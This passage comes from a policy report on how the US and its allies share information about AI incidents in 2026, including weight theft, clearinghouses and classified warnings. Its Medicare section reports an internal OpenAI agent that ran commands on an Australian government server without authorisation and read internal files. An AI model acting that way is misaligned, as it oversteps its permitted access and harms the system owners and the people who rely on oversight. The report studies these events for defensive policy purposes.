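### The US clearinghouse and the planned AI centre

Most leading AI developers are American, so allies need a reliable contact in the US government. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury 30 days to work with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. The Treasury had to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA.

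The Gold Eagle clearinghouse opened in mid-July. It is meant to stop companies from searching the same software twice, check the flaws they find and get the most dangerous ones repaired first. A White House official said it would search with commercial models such as Anthropic's Mythos, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Reports arrive through VINCE, a website the government operates with Carnegie Mellon University.

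Foreign partners have no clear place in Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) announcement named only US agencies and American companies as partners. Cybersecurity Dive noted at the launch that anyone can report a flaw through VINCE, so an Australian engineer could presumably do so too, but that would not in itself give the engineer access to other people's reports. American operators have another way to learn what Gold Eagle finds, through groups such as WaterISAC, which shares threat information among US water companies. These groups take part in Gold Eagle and pass on relevant findings to their members.

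In July the NSA (2026) and CISA published guidance with Japan's response centre and the Netherlands' cyber agency on how organisations should handle flaws that outside researchers report. US agencies could use these relationships to share Gold Eagle's findings abroad, but the US government has not publicly set out a procedure for this.

Gold Eagle would be of limited use in a live breach. In *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein advises companies to keep reporting active incidents through the existing channels. If a thief used an unknown flaw in the host's software to steal the weights, the flaw could be reported to Gold Eagle and the theft to CISA or the FBI. Someone would then have to connect the two reports quickly, because other companies that use the same software might be targeted next.

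Katie Moussouris, who advises organisations on handling reports of flaws, told Cybersecurity Dive that the centre behind VINCE lacks the analysts for a programme of this size. Reports could wait for weeks or months. She also warned that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. Sharing the information with foreign partners could increase the risk, since it might leak from any of them. Giving each partner access only to the flaws it can help repair would reduce that risk.

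The AI-ISAC would match the ministry's needs more closely. An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) collects threat information from companies in one industry and distributes it to the others. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for one for AI security. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* describes it as a formal channel for threat intelligence, flaws and incident reports involving AI systems. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it could cover weaknesses in the models themselves. A developer that discovered a new way to steal model weights could then use it to warn competitors.

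In February 2026 the AI-ISAC existed only as a draft memo with no launch date, and by early December there was no public sign that it had opened. The plan concerns US critical infrastructure and gives no role to allies. That could change, because some existing American centres, including the one for finance, already admit foreign companies.

Until then, CISA is the obvious contact for an allied cyber agency, and it offers ways to share information on AI incidents with international partners. However, its position within the US government has weakened. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that in November the White House was promoting an AI task force that did not include CISA. Experts feared that the task force would struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. An Australian official who contacted CISA might have the same difficulty if another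 part of the US government held the information.

### A theft that crosses three jurisdictions

In the earlier theft example, the developer and the cloud host learned at 9 a.m. on Monday 7 December 2026 that someone had copied the model's weights. Suppose the host is German, and the intruder could also read the clerks' prompts, which contained Australian patients' claims. The news could then spread by several routes.

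| Message | Reason to send it | What could stop or delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Host to Germany's Federal Office for Information Security | NIS2 | The host decides that the incident is not significant |
| Host to developer, with details of the exposed prompts | Contract and EU privacy law | The host wants to establish who was at fault first |
| Developer to ministry | Contract | The developer fears losing customers |
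| Developer to CISA | Voluntary | Fear of lawsuits or publicity |
| Ministry to Australia's privacy regulator and patients | Australian law, if serious harm is likely | The ministry does not know whose claims the intruder read |
| Germany to other EU countries | NIS2, if the incident affects them | Germany withholds details to protect national security |
| Germany to the US or Australia | NIS2 allows it but does not require it | Lack of an established contact, or limits set by the host |
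| CISA to Australia's cyber agency | Five Eyes cooperation | Classification, or limits set by the developer |

The ministry would probably hear fastest from the developer, because that takes only one message. A warning sent from the host to the German authorities, then to Australia's cyber agency and then to the ministry would take three. If each organisation took 24 hours to check and approve it, the ministry would hear on Thursday. The ministry should therefore rely on its contract for news of its own breach. Allied channels matter more for organisations that have no contract with either company, such as a Canadian hospital that has a different AI supplier but is exposed to the same vulnerable software through it.

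An intelligence agency watching a foreign state's computers might see a stolen model there before the developer noticed the theft. The agency would then have to warn the developer, and the main obstacle would be that the intelligence is classified.

#### Classified evidence

The agency that collects a piece of intelligence customarily decides who may receive it. The NSA might give its Five Eyes partners a full account of the thief but give Germany only a list of internet addresses, to avoid revealing how it knew. The German hosting company may be the only one that can cut off the intruder, but it would have the least information to help it decide whether to do so. Engineers at the Australian ministry might also be given too little information if they lacked security clearances, even though Australia is in the Five Eyes.

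The usual solution is to separate the useful facts from their source. A message such as "Block these addresses and replace the keys on this server" tells the host what to do without revealing who was listening. But people have to write and approve the message, and the host has to trust it without seeing the evidence, which is hard when it calls for disconnecting a service that thousands of customers use.

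Trust between the US and its allies may be declining. The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) says US allies are reassessing their intelligence needs and moving towards greater autonomy. Allies that depend less on American intelligence could become better at detecting attacks themselves, but if they also shared less, each government would have less of the evidence.

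#### Patients' privacy

Privacy law does not usually prevent a company from sharing an attacker's internet address or a copy of malicious software. With an AI system, however, the evidence may be mixed with private data. If an attacker planted instructions in a clinic's notes, those notes would be the most useful evidence for other defenders, but they would also describe a patient's illness.

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act requires companies to remove personal information that they know is unrelated to a threat before they share data about it. The developer could send only the hostile instructions. But investigators sometimes need the surrounding text to understand why the model obeyed, and someone has to read the notes to decide what to remove. The ministry could agree in advance who may read the notes and keep a tool that replaces patients' details with invented ones.

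#### Commercial secrecy and US law

The developer may not want its competitors to know that its best model has been stolen, or how its servers are arranged. If it puts a strict Traffic Light Protocol label on its report, CISA may not be able to give Australia or Germany the details they need.

The 2015 Act protects companies that share signs of a threat with the US federal government or with other private organisations, but its definitions exclude foreign governments. The developer would not have that protection if it sent a warning directly to Germany's or Australia's cyber agency, or to Australia's health ministry. Its lawyers might therefore prefer to tell CISA and let CISA inform the allies, which would add a step and make the arrangement depend on CISA.

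Congress has extended the Act only until 11 December 2026, while banks, utilities and other industries want it to last until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). In the example, the extension ends on the Friday after the theft. If the developer sent CISA the thief's internet addresses on Thursday, the Act would protect it. If its investigators found more addresses the following Monday and Congress had not extended the Act again, its lawyers might tell it to wait before sending them.

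## How has allied cooperation worked in real incidents?

Only a few public cases show how allies cooperate on AI incidents. In 2026, these included an AI agent's breach of an Australian government website, a discovery that weakened some of the internet's encryption, and two decisions the US government made without its allies.

### The Medicare data portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Australian case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November. Between 4 and 5 a.m. Australian time on Friday 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service,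 a public website that produces reports on Medicare use.

OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, that the agent had used the public interface to run instructions on the server without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

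Some security researchers doubted that this was a hack. Two days after the prime minister disclosed the incident, Martin (2026) found in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that the portal's archived code directed visitors to an entrance that needed no login, so the agent may have only followed the website's directions. OpenAI's email, which ministers released a few days later, makes that less likely, because an open entrance does not explain how the agent made the server carry out its instructions. Services Australia also confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability. But neither side had released the agent's logs when Martin wrote, and outsiders can't check exactly what the agent did without them.

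The news took more than three months to reach the public.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has not yet recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI knows but has not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| The warning has reached a government inbox but not the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |
| The prime minister's office knows but the public does not | 19 to 23 September | 4 days |

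OpenAI found the Medicare portal breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs after the Hugging Face break-in. It says it wanted to finish investigating before giving Australia a detailed account, but now accepts that it should have shared its early findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Services Australia needed only a short message to take the portal offline or repair it. Until it did so, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it.

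OpenAI eventually emailed its warning to a public address for security tips, not to Services Australia's security operations centre, which works around the clock. The email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on a Thursday, and staff first saw it on Friday afternoon during a daily check of the inbox. Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber agency in the Five Eyes, on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details a week later. Earlier that month, acting prime minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who by Marles's account did not mention the breach.

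There is no public sign that any US agency knew about the breach before Australia did. If none did, the Five Eyes agencies had nothing to pass on. OpenAI caused the longest delays because it was slow to notice the breach and then slow to report it. Services Australia added a shorter delay. The AI reporting rules in the EU, California and New York would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia. A supplier contract would not have helped either, because the agent came from OpenAI's own training and testing, not from a service Services Australia had bought. OpenAI could have used an allied channel by telling CISA or the Australian Signals Directorate in August.

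The Australian government responded with a taskforce and a rapid review, and it plans AI safety legislation for 2027. A legal deadline for telling victims could shorten the 29 days, but not the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, because a developer can't report a breach it hasn't noticed. To shorten the 54 days, the law would also have to require developers to monitor what their agents do on other people's systems.

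OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to help create ways for developers and governments to disclose such incidents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that it also promised money for Australia's cyber defences and a local response task force. These promises may help Australia, but a hospital in Canada would still depend on OpenAI choosing to contact it.

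### The cryptographic weaknesses

An ally learned of a different kind of discovery before the public did. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found flaws in some of the encryption the internet relies on. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so patching one product would not remove them. They do not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

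On 2 December the NSA had already warned operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, but it did not explain what the companies had discovered. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. He said the NCSC had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

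Whitehouse also clarified that the NSA's warning was not connected to research Anthropic had published two days earlier, on 30 November, about a theoretical quantum attack against the standards meant to replace today's encryption. The warning had left this unclear. The conflicting warnings still rattled markets, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), which was published on the day the US government and the two companies issued statements to calm fears.

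This is the clearest public example from 2026 of developers reporting an AI discovery to their own government, which then passed it to an ally. It was easier than the Medicare breach. The companies had found someone else's weakness during deliberate tests, so reporting it did not mean admitting a failure of their own. They also had an obvious contact in their own government, while OpenAI had to find the right people in a foreign one.

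The secrecy makes it impossible to tell how well the arrangement worked. The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly" but will not say exactly when they found them, and the NCSC has not publicly said when it learned of them. The Americans may have told Britain within hours or after months. It is also unclear whether Australia, Canada, New Zealand or any EU country received the same briefing.

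The companies and agencies have also not named the algorithms or published how much computing an attack would need, and Whitehouse declined to say whether the threat involved quantum computers. He expected the threat to remain a national security matter rather than something criminals could exploit, but outsiders can't test that judgement without the technical details.

The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold the method, but an organisation that does not know which algorithms are weak cannot decide which of its systems to fix first. For example, encryption protects patient claims sent from the Australian ministry to its assistant in Europe. The ministry could ask its supplier when it will adopt the new standards, but could not tell whether that connection is among the most urgent to fix.

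The warning has changed the companies' plans more than Britain's. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own switch by several years, to the first half of 2027. The NCSC still asks organisations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, though Whitehouse stressed that the deadline was not optional. The public evidence doesn't show whether the companies are moving about three and a half years earlier because they consider the threat more urgent, or only because two technology companies can move faster than a whole country.

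### When the US cut off its allies

On 12 June the US Commerce Department restricted sharing by barring foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Anthropic's two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Because the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, the company turned both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

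Defenders use such models to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. The UK's AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release, but the order made no exception for British testers. Britain asked for an exemption and was reportedly told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The EU was offered access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and lost it within days.

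The US government was worried that someone could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in playing down the danger, said the order gave no specific details and that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. A US official also told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the US national security apparatus had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. On that reasoning, allied defenders would have to wait until American systems were safer.

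On 26 June the government allowed more than 100 US companies and agencies to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide, while Mythos 5 was at first available only to US-based organisations that the government had approved. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that, in return for a calmer relationship, Anthropic said it would let federal authorities test its leading models before release and would set up research teams to work on government priorities.

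The Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it chooses, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). In early July the EU was still negotiating for access to Mythos and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. The Five Eyes security ministers later promised to work on access to such models, but they could not guarantee it because the Commerce Department kept its power to withdraw it.

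The US government acted alone on evidence it considered serious, although at least one ally had people who had already tested the safeguards. No company had failed to report an incident. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that restricting allied access weakens the evidence and trust that governments would need in a shared crisis. The US might argue that a secret method of bypassing safeguards is safer with fewer users, which could justify a short pause while experts investigate. But that doesn't explain why allied defenders had to wait longer than American companies.

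### An advisory without allied signatures

The US also acted alone on 8 September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. None of the allies signed it, although agencies from all the Five Eyes countries had backed joint guidance on AI security in 2024.

The reason for the missing allied signatures is not public. Allies may have been unable to check the evidence, some of which came from American companies. They may not have wanted to accuse China, or the US may not have asked them to sign. Allied agencies could have received the evidence privately, so the missing signatures do not prove that the US withheld it.

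Without allied signatures, the advisory is less useful as a deterrent. China could dismiss it as an American complaint, which would be harder if Britain, Japan and Germany had examined the evidence and reached the same conclusion. Joint attribution would need a stronger case, because some of the advisory's dates do not fit the models it names and the evidence of Chinese state involvement is thin. An ally might reasonably refuse to sign until the US had addressed those problems.

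### What officials did in an invented crisis

RAND Europe, the UK's AISI and the Canadian research institute Mila tested how governments might respond to a larger emergency. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises with senior policymakers from Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each exercise, 15 to 20 officials played members of a cabinet.

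In the first part, criminals used a fictional model called FlowGPT to carry out many cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. In the second part, a rival released an equally capable model that had few safety limits and was free for anyone to download, so the government could no longer stop the attacks by putting pressure on one developer.

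Officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to one. They had no reliable way to evaluate the model themselves, so they depended on a risk assessment from the company they were supposed to control. International cooperation was necessary, but negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. Participants wanted arrangements that governments could activate quickly.

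They also debated whether to share threat intelligence only with a small group of trusted allies or much more widely, possibly even with adversaries. A small group can exchange more detail with less risk of a leak. But criminals who use a freely available model can attack any country, so even a rival government might help stop them.

The officials found that giving the most exposed organisations specific, practical information was more useful than issuing broad warnings or staying silent. This approach was hard to apply to the December cryptography warning, because naming the most exposed systems might have revealed the weakness.

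These exercises are better evidence of where officials expect problems than of how allies would behave. The participants were not under attack, and the scenario involved criminals misusing a model, not stealing one. The players in each session acted as a single cabinet, so the sessions, like the Five Eyes countries' separate exercises, did not test whether governments could work together.

### Objections to closer sharing

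Companies may share less if regulators or courts can use their reports against them. OpenAI's email to Services Australia led to a taskforce and scrutiny in parliament, and California's lawsuit cites incidents that OpenAI had described to investigators. A company's lawyers could conclude that saying little is safer. But OpenAI's delay also drew complaints, and the company had to apologise for it.

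Governments could protect early warnings without excusing the breach. For example, a law could bar regulators from using a notice sent within 72 hours as evidence but still let them investigate the incident by other means. US law would also need to extend its existing protection to warnings sent directly to foreign governments. Such protection might not have made OpenAI write to Australia sooner, since the company said it waited to complete its investigation.

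#### Dependence on American developers

Allied governments can also become too dependent on companies from one country. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) cites an estimate that Europe controls less than 5 per cent of the world's AI infrastructure and the US 75 per cent. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that Europeans would not buy American models if the US could switch them off overnight. If Britain or France planned its defences around an American model, it could lose access during the emergency the model was meant for.

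Cooperation is still useful despite this dependence, but governments have reason to make it more reliable. European governments could keep a less capable model on their own computers as a backup, as Hugging Face did when commercial models refused to analyse the July attack. They could also fund their own testers and require access to a model as a condition of buying it. Shamir and colleagues recommend using public funding and procurement to get more information from developers. Funding and procurement give governments some influence over a company, but the company cannot promise access that its own government forbids.

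#### The risk of leaks

The risk of a leak grows with the number of countries that know a secret. In a hypothetical example where each country has an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking the details of a weakness, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent with five countries and 45 per cent with 30. For this reason, the US might tell Britain about a cryptographic weakness before it tells the whole EU.

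Agencies can reduce the risk by sharing what to do and withholding how the attack works. The NSA did this in its December warning when it told network operators to change their encryption but did not name the weak algorithms. The method works best when the same action protects everyone. It is less helpful when an organisation can fix only a few systems at once, or when the action is expensive and people need evidence before they will pay for it.

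#### Does sharing prevent attacks?

There is little direct evidence that sharing reduces harm, and this is the hardest objection to answer. In the Medicare case, a US warning might have helped, but there is no sign that any US agency had one to give. In the cryptography case, Britain received the information, but no one has publicly shown that it prevented an attack. Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already covered about 70 per cent of the UK's internet traffic, but most of that coverage must have come from upgrades made before the December warning, so it is not evidence that sharing worked.

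The benefit of shared warnings is difficult to measure because an attack that a warning prevented may leave no trace. Comparing organisations that receive warnings with those that don't can also mislead. Suppose 2 per cent of a sharing group's members suffer a breach in a year, compared with 5 per cent of similar-looking organisations outside it. The members may have joined because they had larger security teams, which could also explain their lower breach rate. Researchers could learn more by comparing organisations that received the same warning at different times for reasons unrelated to their security, such as a backlog at the agency that issued it. They would need records of when each organisation received the warning, acted on it and first came under attack, but companies and governments rarely publish such records.

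Warnings may be worth sending even when the evidence that they help is weak, because acting on one can cost little compared with a breach. If each recipient spent $1,000 acting on a warning and a breach cost $1 million, the warning would pay for itself by preventing one breach among 1,000 recipients. But an organisation that received 300 such warnings a year would spend $300,000 on them, and its staff might start ignoring them. Agencies therefore need to check which warnings recipients act on and stop sending those that don't help anyone.
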